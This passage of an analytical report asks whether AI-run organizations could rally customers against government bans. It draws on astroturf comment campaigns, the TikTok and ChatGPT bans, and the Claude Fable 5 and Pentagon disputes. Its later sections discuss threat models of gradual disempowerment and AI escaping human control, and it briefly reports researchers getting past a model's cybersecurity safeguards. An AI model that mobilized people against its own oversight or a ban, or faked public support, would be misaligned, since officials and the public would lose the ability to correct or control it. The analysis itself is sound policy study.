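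The cases do show that a few people will write, publish and recruit for an AI character unpaid. An AI manager that chatted with its customers might attract some followers like this, even if nobody planned it. That is an inference, and there is no sign that any of Lopez's users lobbied an official for a business. A handful of devotees could also embarrass an organization that wanted legislators to see its customers as ordinary people who needed their groceries.

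### Fabricated support

An organization without enough real supporters could fabricate support by sending messages or creating accounts in the names of citizens who do not exist or did not agree to speak.

Organizations can fake public support without AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic. It received 22 million public comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake, according to The Contrarian's *I Typed 'Block the Merger.' AI Revised it to 'Drop Your Opposition.'* Broadband companies paid for millions of the fake comments through public relations firms, which used the names of dead and invented people. New York's attorney general also traced millions of fake comments opposing the repeal to one college student. In 2023 the attorney general fined some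 of the firms that took part, and Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* criticized the fines as small. The industry wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". He had proposed the repeal himself, so the comments probably did more to justify the decision than to cause it.

Language models made convincing letters easier to produce. In a 2020 field experiment, the Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, as The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the other half after the researchers gave it examples of the students' work. The emails argued for left-wing or right-wing positions on guns, abortion, education, health care, policing and taxes. Legislators'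 response rates to the student and GPT-3 emails differed by 2% overall and did not differ on three of the six issues, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

The experiment suggests that legislators' offices could not reliably recognize AI-written letters even in 2020, and models have improved greatly since. But a reply doesn't show that a letter changed any legislator's vote, since many offices answer almost everything with a form letter.

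In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District in Southern California was about to vote on rules setting fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually gets only a few comments on an agenda item, but a campaign sent it more than 20,000 emails through CiviClick, and it rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reported that, according to agency insiders, the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision.

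The agency's cybersecurity staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. Five replies are too few for a useful estimate, since the result is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the letters being false. People whose names were misused may also be more likely to reply. The role of AI is uncertain too, because CiviClick says the campaign did not use it. The board also faced pressure besides the emails. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and the consultant, Matt Klink, said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

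A similar campaign took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business group used a platform called Speak4 to send letters about air pollution rules. At least ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not agreed to the letters sent in their names, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club supported the Southern California rules, so it has an interest in the matter. The group behind the letters denied using AI.

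A 2026 case falls between real and fabricated support. In August, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians asking them to write to the state's attorney general, who had sued to stop Paramount from buying Warner Bros. Discovery. An archival producer who opposed the merger typed a message on the group's website thanking the attorney general for blocking it. She wrote in The Contrarian that the site's AI tool returned a letter in her name urging him to drop his opposition and describing a period of unemployment she had never mentioned. She could still read the letter before deciding whether to send it. The tool's maker calls such letters "AI-assisted" and says the campaign is independent of Paramount, but he would not say who was paying for it.

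A tool like this could stop users from rewriting a company's message to ask for safeguards, as Uber's riders may have done. An AI-run organization that used one would get letters that each read like one person's own story, as in a genuine campaign, but all asked for the same thing. This is an inference from one person's experience, and some users would notice the change and complain, as she did.

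### When officials stop believing letters

Once officials know that some letters are false and can't tell which, they have reason to discount all of them. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 letters against a ban, and a check suggests that half are false. If staff count each letter as half a person, they reach the right total of 500. A month later, 400 genuine letters arrive on another subject. If staff still expect half to be false, they count 200, and every honest writer loses half their influence. Honest writers can't make up for the discount, but a fabricator can by sending twice as many letters, which lowers trust further.

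Officials may still give weight to the number of messages they receive. The air board's staff doubted the emails, but the board voted as the emails asked. In 2017, a Wall Street Journal investigation found thousands of comments to federal agencies from people who were dead, did not exist or had never written them. According to Straight Arrow News' *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs*, most of the agencies the Journal contacted said they kept such comments on the public record or told people to ask about having them removed. However, Hertel-Fernandez's experiment with congressional aides suggests that some offices already pay little attention to volume.

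General distrust of letters would probably hurt an AI-run organization more than a company with human managers, because officials would expect software to write its letters. A rival could exploit this by sending obviously false letters in the organization's favor, and an official who already wanted a ban could dismiss genuine letters as fakes. Customers would then have to do things that are harder to forge, such as testifying in person, meeting a legislator or giving an address that staff could check. Kratom users might do this, but few grocery customers would. These inferences suggest that persuasion and letters that are easy to produce would help an AI-run organization less as more people used them.

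Ordinary citizens might also write less if they thought nobody would believe them. Researchers on a project listed by the Social Science Research Council plan to test this with a survey experiment but have not reported results.

Agencies and lawmakers have begun to respond to AI-generated public comments. The Bay Area air district has indicated that it may replace its email system with a comment website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). In August 2026 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1159 and sent it to the governor. The bill would prohibit anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person had contacted an agency, and it would let agencies treat messages from bots differently from messages from people. People could still use a chatbot to improve their own letters. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon,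 who wrote the bill, said that "AI is not entitled to three minutes at the school board meeting". CiviClick supports the bill and says its platform already complies.

The bill would not stop an AI-run organization from persuading real customers to write to officials. It may even help such an organization, since officials would have more reason to believe the letters they still received. But lawmakers admitted that AI-written letters are getting harder to detect, and a ban that an agency can't enforce will mostly restrain people who already obey the law.

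### What the law requires now

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays to contact officials. Companies must register if they employ or hire such people and spend more than a set amount. An AI system is not an individual in the usual legal sense, so an organization whose AI system wrote to members of Congress on its own might not have to register. No court appears to have decided the question, and a human who supervised the messages might count as the lobbyist. The Act covers contacts with officials but not appeals to the public, so a campaign like Uber's would not require federal registration, whether people or an AI system ran it. Some states require reports on such campaigns, though.

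An AI system cannot own money, so the organization itself would have to pay for any election spending. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American companies have been able to spend unlimited amounts on political advertising that they do not coordinate with a candidate, though they may not give company money directly to candidates for federal office. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending in American elections and from taking part in a company's decisions about such spending. It has no matching rule for AI systems, so a company could apparently let its AI manager decide which advertisements to buy. The company could also fund a ballot measure, as Uber and its allies did in California.

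Laws requiring bots to identify themselves cover only some cases. California's 2019 Bot Act requires automated accounts to disclose that they are bots when someone uses them to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A bot that asked customers to write to a regulator would probably fall outside it, because no election is involved. A newer California law, effective 1 January 2027, forbids large companies to pass off a customer-service chatbot as human. It also requires disclosure where a reasonable person could be misled, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is already obvious.

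The new California law applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small AI-run shop would be exempt. Besides disclosure, the law requires companies to offer customers human help during business hours and to try in good faith to connect them with a person within 15 minutes. A large AI-run organization with millions of customers in California would therefore need human support staff, who could speak up for it in ways its software could not.

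## Can governments act against a service that millions use?

TikTok is the clearest test so far. In March 2024 it asked its 170 million American users to call Congress and oppose a bill that threatened it. The bill became law within seven weeks. The government then did not enforce the law for a year, and the app stayed in operation under new owners.

### TikTok's appeal to its users

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and many American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. On 5 March 2024, members of both parties introduced a House bill to force a sale. If ByteDance kept TikTok, the bill would bar app stores from offering it and American companies from hosting it.

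Two days later, on the morning of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's vote, TikTok sent users a notification that read "Congress is planning a total ban of TikTok" and asked them to call their representatives, as Gizmodo's *TikTok's Campaign to Stop U.S. Ban 'Backfires,' Enraging Congress* reported. The message did not mention that a sale would avoid the ban. Aides told Semafor that some offices had received as many as 50 calls. The committee approved the bill that afternoon, 50 to 0.

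Miami-Dade's commissioners had backed down after a similar appeal by Uber, but TikTok's appeal seems to have hardened its opponents. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) linked the rare unanimous vote to lawmakers' anger. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who led the bill, argued that TikTok had just demonstrated the danger of a foreign-controlled app by misleading Americans to influence Congress.

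The calls may not have changed many votes in either direction. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *TikTok on the Clock* describes nearly a year of bipartisan work before the bill appeared, and committee members attended a classified hearing on the day they voted. The full House passed the bill by 352 to 65 on 13 March (Miller, 2024, *US House of Representatives Overwhelmingly Passes Bill Aimed at TikTok*).

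TikTok then asked users to call their senators, as NTD's *TikTok Urges Users to Call Congress After House Passes Bill* (2024) reported. The Senate acted only after the House put a revised version of the bill into a foreign aid package, which President Biden signed on 24 April. The revision gave ByteDance about nine months to sell instead of six, which moved the deadline past the November election to 19 January 2025, the day before the next president took office. No candidate therefore had to face voters with the app shut down. There is no evidence that TikTok's users won this change, but it is the kind of caution we would expect from lawmakers facing platform power.

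### The ruling and the shutdown

TikTok and a group of its users sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. To politicians, the app's 170 million users are potential voters, but the justices treated its popularity as part of the government's case because a foreign government might obtain those users' data. "TikTok's scale and susceptibility to foreign adversary control", along with the data it collected, justified singling it out, according to the passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown*.

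The law exposed app stores and hosting companies, not TikTok's viewers, to fines of up to $5,000 for each user they helped to reach the app. For 170 million users, the maximum would be $850 billion. Even if no government would have tried to collect the full amount, the companies could not ignore a risk of that size.

TikTok went offline late on 18 January. Tech Policy Press reported that Biden had decided not to enforce the ban in his last days in office. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, had vowed to save it. On 19 January Trump promised an order delaying enforcement, and the app came back about 14 hours after it had shut down, with a message thanking him. A president's promise not to collect fines doesn't cancel them, and Apple and Google did not offer the app for download again until 13 February.

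The shutdown was too short to show how much users would have missed TikTok. In the days before it, hundreds of thousands of Americans joined Xiaohongshu, another Chinese app, partly as a protest. They evidently did not share Congress's worry about Chinese ownership. Their switch also showed that people who only wanted something to watch could find it elsewhere within minutes. Creators had more to lose, since they could not take their followers with them.

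### A year without enforcement

The law let the president extend the deadline for TikTok's sale once, by 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was under way. Trump had no sale to certify on 20 January 2025, but he suspended enforcement for 75 days and signed another order each time the delay ran out. Tokmakov (2026), in *TikTok Deal Finalized 2026*, counts five orders. The last extended the delay to 23 January 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026).

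Users may have contributed to the delay. Trump, who had millions of followers on TikTok, said that it had helped him with young voters. Support for a ban had also fallen, from 50% of Americans in March 2023 to about a third two years later, according to the Pew Research Center.

But there are other explanations. Trump had already turned against the ban by March 2024. A major Republican donor had a large stake in ByteDance. The app also became part of trade talks with China, whose government had to approve the export of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Nobody outside the White House can say how much each mattered.

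For a year, officials had the legal power to close TikTok and did not use it. Trump no longer wanted a ban, so their inaction does not show that the service was too popular to ban. The members of Congress who wanted the law had already passed it in an election year, despite calls from users.

### The sale

ByteDance closed the deal on 22 January 2026. The American investment firm Silver Lake, the technology company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each took 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9% (Schulze, *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US*, 2026). Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold most of the rest. A board of seven directors oversees the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *TikTok US is finally a done deal* (2026). TikTok reported 200 million American users and 7.5 million businesses by then.

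Whether the deal satisfied the law is open to dispute. The law barred the new owners from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm or on sharing data. Under the deal, Oracle secures the algorithm in its American cloud, but ByteDance licenses it to the new company and keeps parts of the advertising and shopping business. The law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump decided that this one did.

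Users did not keep ByteDance in control of the app, and they may not have cared who owned it. They kept the app, with their followers and videos. The app was also worth buying because it had so many users, whereas a service with few users might have found no buyer and closed. As with UberPop, this suggests that customers' support would protect an AI-run organization's service but leave its AI manager exposed to a transfer of control.

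A government can also ban an app without offering a sale as an alternative. In June 2020, two weeks after a deadly border clash with Chinese troops, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. TikTok had roughly 200 million users there, about as many as it later had in the United States. The ban took effect within a day or so, and the government made it permanent in January 2021. Instagram began offering short videos in India within weeks, and many creators moved there. A nationalist mood probably made protest risky, and the American law was never tested under such conditions.

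### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In late March 2023, eight weeks after its order against the companion app Replika, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train ChatGPT, and it objected that the service did not check users' ages. A leak had also exposed some users' payment details and chat titles. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

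In April the authority listed what OpenAI had to do before its service could return. The company had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to the use of that data in training, and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to plan a stronger age check and run an information campaign. OpenAI made the first changes and restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began.

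Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate, but the regulator is independent of the government and kept its conditions. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's expectation that unelected regulators are harder to sway than politicians. It is not strong support, though, because no large campaign by Italian users is known to have pressured the regulator.

Many users had little reason to campaign because they could get round the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, found that searches for software that hides a user's location rose after the ban, as did use of Tor, a network that does the same. Using data from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, they also compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians'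 output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

The size of that drop may not be reliable. In a later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists found that the ban briefly increased the quantity and quality of less experienced programmers' work, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. Together, the results suggest that the disruption was short and that programmers depended on ChatGPT less than the first figure implies, at least in the spring of 2023, when most users had been using it for only a few months. Programmers are also better than most people at getting round a block. Customers of an AI-run grocer could not get round one, because officials could stop the deliveries, so a ban would leave more people with a reason to object.

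### Who acted against Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June 2026 and gave no details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular AI model.

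The dispute had begun when Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own testing, eight other models, three of them from other companies, could produce the same code. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the order was proportionate.

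Experts and lawmakers were the visible defenders. Within two days, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders, headed by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, sent the government an open letter asking it to lift the order, SC Media reported. A security executive told the outlet that attackers would have such models anyway, while defenders followed the rules. Some signers had warned in April about the dangers of the related Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

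On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent the Commerce Department twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also pointed out that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on such systems, but did not mention complaints from voters.

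Anthropic did not ask customers to pressure officials. It apologized to them, said the order was probably a misunderstanding, and repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process. Customers who had upgraded to get the model could cancel and receive a partial refund, according to Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable*. Some of the most engaged users were already annoyed with the company. Two days before the order, developers had accused it of "secret sabotage" over hidden limits on the model (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

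The suspension ended after 18 days because Anthropic and the government reached terms. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless requests. The company also promised officials early access to its most capable new models, and staff to help test them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had its own reasons to settle. The experts' letter may have helped, but there is no sign that it decided the matter.

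Customers did have some influence over Anthropic. In July the company planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions and charge for it by use. After complaints online, it extended access to 12 July (Android Authority, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, 2026) and then to 19 July. Willison (2026) attributed the second extension to GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparable OpenAI model that subscribers could switch to. Being able to switch easily gave customers power over the company, but it also made the company's product easier for a government to suspend.

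A poll taken during the suspension suggests that a public campaign would have been difficult. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults between 18 and 29 June. Asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. Of all respondents, 81% thought the government should be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. That question takes the risk as established, which Anthropic disputed.

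### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's other dispute with Anthropic was about what a supplier may refuse to do. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 and in September asked for it to be available for "all lawful uses". According to the company's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Talks broke down in late February 2026, and in early March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk* reported that it was the first American company to receive the label, previously kept for firms from adversary countries, and defense contractors had to certify that they did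 not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

On 25 February, Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), the foundation reports that 47% called penalizing Anthropic government overreach and 29% called it necessary for national security. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and the result does not show that anyone would have acted on their opinion. The department went ahead with the designation a week later.

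People in the government who depended on Claude were in a weak position to defend it. Until shortly before the dispute, it had been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Manson and Eastland reported in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that the military was still using it in operations against Iran on the day the label took effect. A researcher at Georgetown University told them that removing it would be "painful for all involved". The military's dependence led Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to allow six months for the change but did not prevent the decision, because officers and analysts can't campaign against their own secretary.

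Dependence on Claude was also part of the department's argument. An official told Manson and Eastland that a vendor could not be allowed to restrict a critical capability. If Claude had been one tool among many, its limits would have mattered less. OpenAI soon agreed to supply its models for classified work, and Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk "effective immediately"* described this as a potential replacement.

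The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled against the government over a parallel designation under another law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case. The company says the label has cost it billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, but investors valued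 it at $380 billion when the label took effect and $965 billion in May. Customers elsewhere kept the company in business without having to lobby for it.

### What weakened the users

| Case | Users | Nearest substitute | Reason for action | Who mobilized | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, United States, 2024–26 | 170 million, later over 200 million | Short videos on Instagram and YouTube | Foreign control and data collection | The company and its users | Law passed and upheld, then a year without enforcement and a sale |
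| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Not known for Italy | Other chatbots, or ChatGPT through location-hiding software | Privacy and children's access | Some politicians, but no large user campaign known | Back after about four weeks, with changes |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | "Hundreds of millions", according to Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 and rival models | Bypass of cybersecurity safeguards | Security experts and four House members | Back after 18 days, with stricter filters |
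| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Not public | OpenAI's models | Supplier's limits on military use | The company, in court | One designation upheld, another struck down |

Officials cited security or child safety in nearly every case, so the table can't show how much those reasons mattered by themselves. They probably helped members of both parties support the TikTok bill without seeming to attack a pastime, and they probably helped in court, where judges tend to defer to the government on national security. But claiming to protect the public was not enough to get the kratom ban through over the opposition of users who believed they had no alternative. Few of the people affected by the four cases above could say the same about the services they used.

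A mild remedy also makes it easier for governments to act. Congress could tell TikTok's users that they would keep the app if ByteDance sold it, and the Italian authority and the Commerce Department both ended their measures once the companies had made changes. Users who are angry about such a measure can blame the company for refusing the terms as easily as they can blame officials for setting them. New York's 2018 limit on Uber was also mild, since it left every existing car on the road. India acted without offering TikTok's users a way to keep the app, so a mild remedy isn't always necessary.

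Distrust is harder to assess because it depends on the question. Americans preferred Anthropic's side on surveillance and weapons, but four months later they preferred the government as a judge of safety. TikTok's opponents could point to a feared controller, the Chinese government, while Anthropic's had no equivalent. That may be why judges have divided over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon but did not divide in the TikTok ruling.

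### Which conditions would apply to an AI-run organization?

We can only infer how these conditions would affect an AI-run organization. Officials could probably cite the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 as a security reason for acting against one. That reason would be stronger for an organization that handled payments or medical files than for a shop. It would be weaker if the organization had run for years without trouble, and its customers would point to that record. A companion service with teenage users would face a child-safety argument from the start.

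The availability of substitutes would vary just as much. An order as sudden as the one against Fable 5 would hardly affect an AI-run grocer's customers, who could shop elsewhere, but it could leave thousands of small firms without the one AI-run supplier they relied on. Acting that fast would give the organization no time to prepare a campaign, but the firms would be calling their legislators within a week. The TikTok law gave longer notice, which was easier on users but also gave the company time to rally them.

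An AI-run organization looks most vulnerable to a remedy that keeps the service running, such as an order to install a human manager. Separating TikTok from ByteDance took two years, partly because the algorithm belonged to a foreign company and another government had a say in its export. Replacing the manager of a domestic business could be much quicker. It would take longer if the AI set thousands of prices and schedules a day that no human team could take over, and it would be impossible if customers came for the AI itself. In those cases, customers would find it harder to believe a promise that the service would continue, and would have more reason to fight the order.

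People may also distrust an AI manager, though nobody has measured how much. An organization that responded to a proposed ban by messaging all its customers, as TikTok did, would risk increasing that distrust. Legislators already worried about AI influencing politics could cite the messages as an example, and more calls from customers would strengthen their case. The organization might do better to let customers organize themselves, as GPT-4o's users did. Officials would then have to determine whether customers had really started the campaign, which would be difficult if the organization's AI system talked with those customers every day.

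## Is such support a democratic check or a loss of control?

Even if officials could establish that the customers had started the campaign themselves and meant what they wrote, they would still have to decide how much weight to give the campaign. Some writers would treat these customers as citizens who know things that officials don't. Others would see their loyalty as one way a government loses the ability to act. Most of these writers did not have AI-run organizations in mind, so applying their arguments here takes some inference.

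### Why officials might listen

Customers know what a service is worth to them, which a regulator usually has to guess. The regulator may also be defending a bad rule. Barry and Pollman note that a rule can survive for decades if it greatly benefits a few people and slightly harms everyone else. If a limit on taxis is worth $10,000 a year to each of 13,000 licence owners and costs each of eight million residents $20, the owners gain $130 million and the residents lose $160 million. But few residents will spend an evening at a council meeting over $20, while the owners have a strong reason to attend.

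The figures above are invented, but the pattern is common. In 1950 fewer than 5% of American workers needed a government licence to do their jobs, and by the mid-2010s more than 30% did. Few people object to licences for surgeons, but in Utah someone who wanted to braid hair faced nearly two years of school and $16,000 in tuition. New York added only about 1,000 taxi medallions in 75 years, and Uber then put almost 12,000 cars on the city's streets in four years.

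Barry and Pollman argue that companies like Uber can correct the imbalance because they organize people whom nobody had organized before, such as taxi passengers. A company can also carry its campaign from city to city, which a mayor with a local following cannot do, and it can force a public debate about a rule that most voters had never noticed. Barry and Pollman call popular support "a good indicator" that a change in the law is an improvement.

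A law requiring every shop to have a human manager might prevent some mistakes, but it would also protect managers from competition, much as a hair-braiding licence protects licensed hairdressers. An AI-run organization could make this argument against such a law, and customers who got lower prices from an AI-run shop would have a fair complaint. Officials who heard only from managers would miss the customers' evidence.

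### When popularity is a poor guide

Barry and Pollman also give reasons to distrust popular support. A small change to the taxi example illustrates the first. If the limit costs each resident $10 instead of $20, the residents lose $80 million and the owners still gain $130 million. The limit now does more good than harm, at least in money, but a company could organize the same number of residents against it just as easily.

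Another difficulty is harm to people outside the community that makes the decision. For example, a town might consider relaxing its limits on water pollution when its river flows on through other cities. A local company could win real support for the change because the people downstream have no vote in the town. Popular support also means less when customers are poorly informed about what they are giving up, or when the service exploits a weakness, as gambling can.

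The company will also want laws that suit it. Tesla, the electric carmaker, campaigned against state laws that made manufacturers sell through independent dealers. New Jersey then allowed it up to four dealerships of its own, under a law that covered only makers of zero-emission cars that already held a state licence before 2014, which in effect meant Tesla alone. Uber opened the taxi trade to competition but also pushed for less insurance and weaker background checks than regulators wanted. Customers who sign a petition to keep a service rarely get to choose which legal terms come with it, although some of Uber's users seem to have tried.

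Deception is another concern. Uber falsely told its New York drivers that city rules barred them from also working for Lyft, and Portland, Oregon, fined the company for breaking the city's lobbying rules. Barry and Pollman worry about giving more political power to companies that treat rules this way.

### Why support might be dangerous

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve human interests as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A government needs workers to tax, clerks to run its offices and soldiers who will follow orders, and any of them can refuse. The paper argues that AI weakens this dependence by doing the work instead, which then weakens deliberate control. People who earn less have less to spend,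 so their choices as consumers count for less. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor have made up about 60% of the economy for a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

A human-run company that harms the public has employees inside it who may object, leak documents or quit. An AI-run organization would have few such employees. Its customers might be the only people with any influence over it, and they see only the service they get and what they are charged for it.

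Institutions have never stopped needing people, so claims about what would happen if they did are hard to test. The nearest evidence Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens, and can therefore ignore them. But Norway has had large oil revenues for half a century and remains a democracy, so institutions that were strong before the money arrived may remain so.

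The paper also describes how one institution can corrupt another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. Smokers were a constituency too, and many sincerely opposed restrictions on a product that was killing them.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of more advanced AI. One of the fifteen is "societal dependence and public support". As people come to rely on AI for work, medicine and companionship, the losses from restricting it become easier to see, and officials who try to do so may face public opposition. Barnett rates this development as difficult to reverse and the political influence of AI companies as reversible, but he expects each to make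 the other worse.

He is writing about the training of new models, and banning one AI-run organization would be a much smaller step. He also gives no evidence for the rating and notes that lost jobs or criminal misuse of AI could shift public opinion the other way. His proposed remedy does fit the cases of TikTok and New York's cap on Uber. He suggests that governments should let people keep using the AI systems they already have, because that makes it politically easier to stop new ones.

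The most extreme version is fictional. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies adopting software that manages staff and makes business decisions. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other, while selling people plenty of goods very cheaply. Even their own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. In one variant of the story, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive". Once the companies no longer need to please anyone, they use up the farmland and water that people live on.

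In the story, low prices are enough to win support, without petitions or messages sent through an app. This is an extreme case of platform power. The story is weakest on ownership, because shareholders and boards are people who also need water, and Critch does not really explain how every one of them loses the ability to change a company's instructions. He attributes this to competition, since a board that slows its company to check on it loses business to boards that don't. That might happen in some industries, but it is less convincing as an account of all of them at once.

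### Does an organization that needs customers answer to them?

An organization that needs people's money, and their votes to prevent a ban, has to keep them reasonably happy. On this view, the support that protects the organization also gives people some control over it. In Critch's scenario, companies become harmful only after they stop needing customers, and Kulveit and colleagues count consumer choice among the ways people keep control.

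Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to ask how long mutual need can protect people. Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI does not care about humans at all. Three quantities matter. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation. The share x_h is what humans must receive to be as well off as they were before AI. The share x̄ is what keeps human workers and institutions functioning. Some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

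θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

The AI gains a fraction 1 − θ of its output from human cooperation, so it will never give up more than that fraction in return. If AI makes resources twice as productive in human hands, humans in the model need half the stock to match their old standard of living, so x_h is 0.5. A deal is then possible while the AI is less than half independent, provided x̄ is no higher than x_h. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, x_h falls to 0.1 and, under the same condition, a deal is possible until the AI is 90% independent. At full independence no deal is possible, however productive the resources become.

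In the model, humans get a second kind of leverage from the damage they could do to the AI if bargaining broke down. If an AI is 80% independent and humans need half the resources, its dependence gives them leverage worth only 20% of its output, so they would need to be able to threaten at least another 30%. Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to shrink as AI becomes more capable, but this is an assumption of the model, not a result. New kinds of work for humans might keep appearing, in which case the AI would still need them. He also accepts that an AI able to get what it wants without taking anything from humans would leave them no worse off.

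The model describes humanity and AI as a whole, but the public's leverage over a single company varies. An AI-run grocer depends on its customers for income, so together they have a great deal of leverage over it. An AI-run firm that sells mostly to other AI-run firms would need the public much less. Mohseni shows that a group of people has leverage only if the AI cannot get the same thing from somebody else. One shopper or one town is easy to replace, but a customers' association that could organize a boycott would not be. People who can organize to defend a company could presumably also organize against it, as GPT-4o's users did against OpenAI.

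Mohseni counts the loss of customers as one of the penalties that keep badly behaved AI systems from spreading. In the model, AI systems that leave humans nothing will spread if the expected penalty is smaller than the share that well-behaved systems leave to humans. Suppose that share is 10%. If people detect a bad system half the time, and it then loses 30% of its resources as customers leave, the expected penalty is 15% and bad systems die out. If half of those customers depend on the system too much to leave, the expected penalty falls to 7.5%, which is too small to stop bad systems from spreading.

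A ban belongs to the second kind of leverage, since it is a penalty that humans can impose if the organization refuses their terms. This suggests a less comfortable reading of a successful campaign against a ban, in which the customers keep their own hold over the organization, since they can still stop buying, but remove the hold everybody else had through the government. That would matter little if the customers' leverage were strong and lasting. If it shrinks, as Mohseni expects, there may be nothing left to replace it. This extends his model to a case he does not discuss.

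### The sceptical reply

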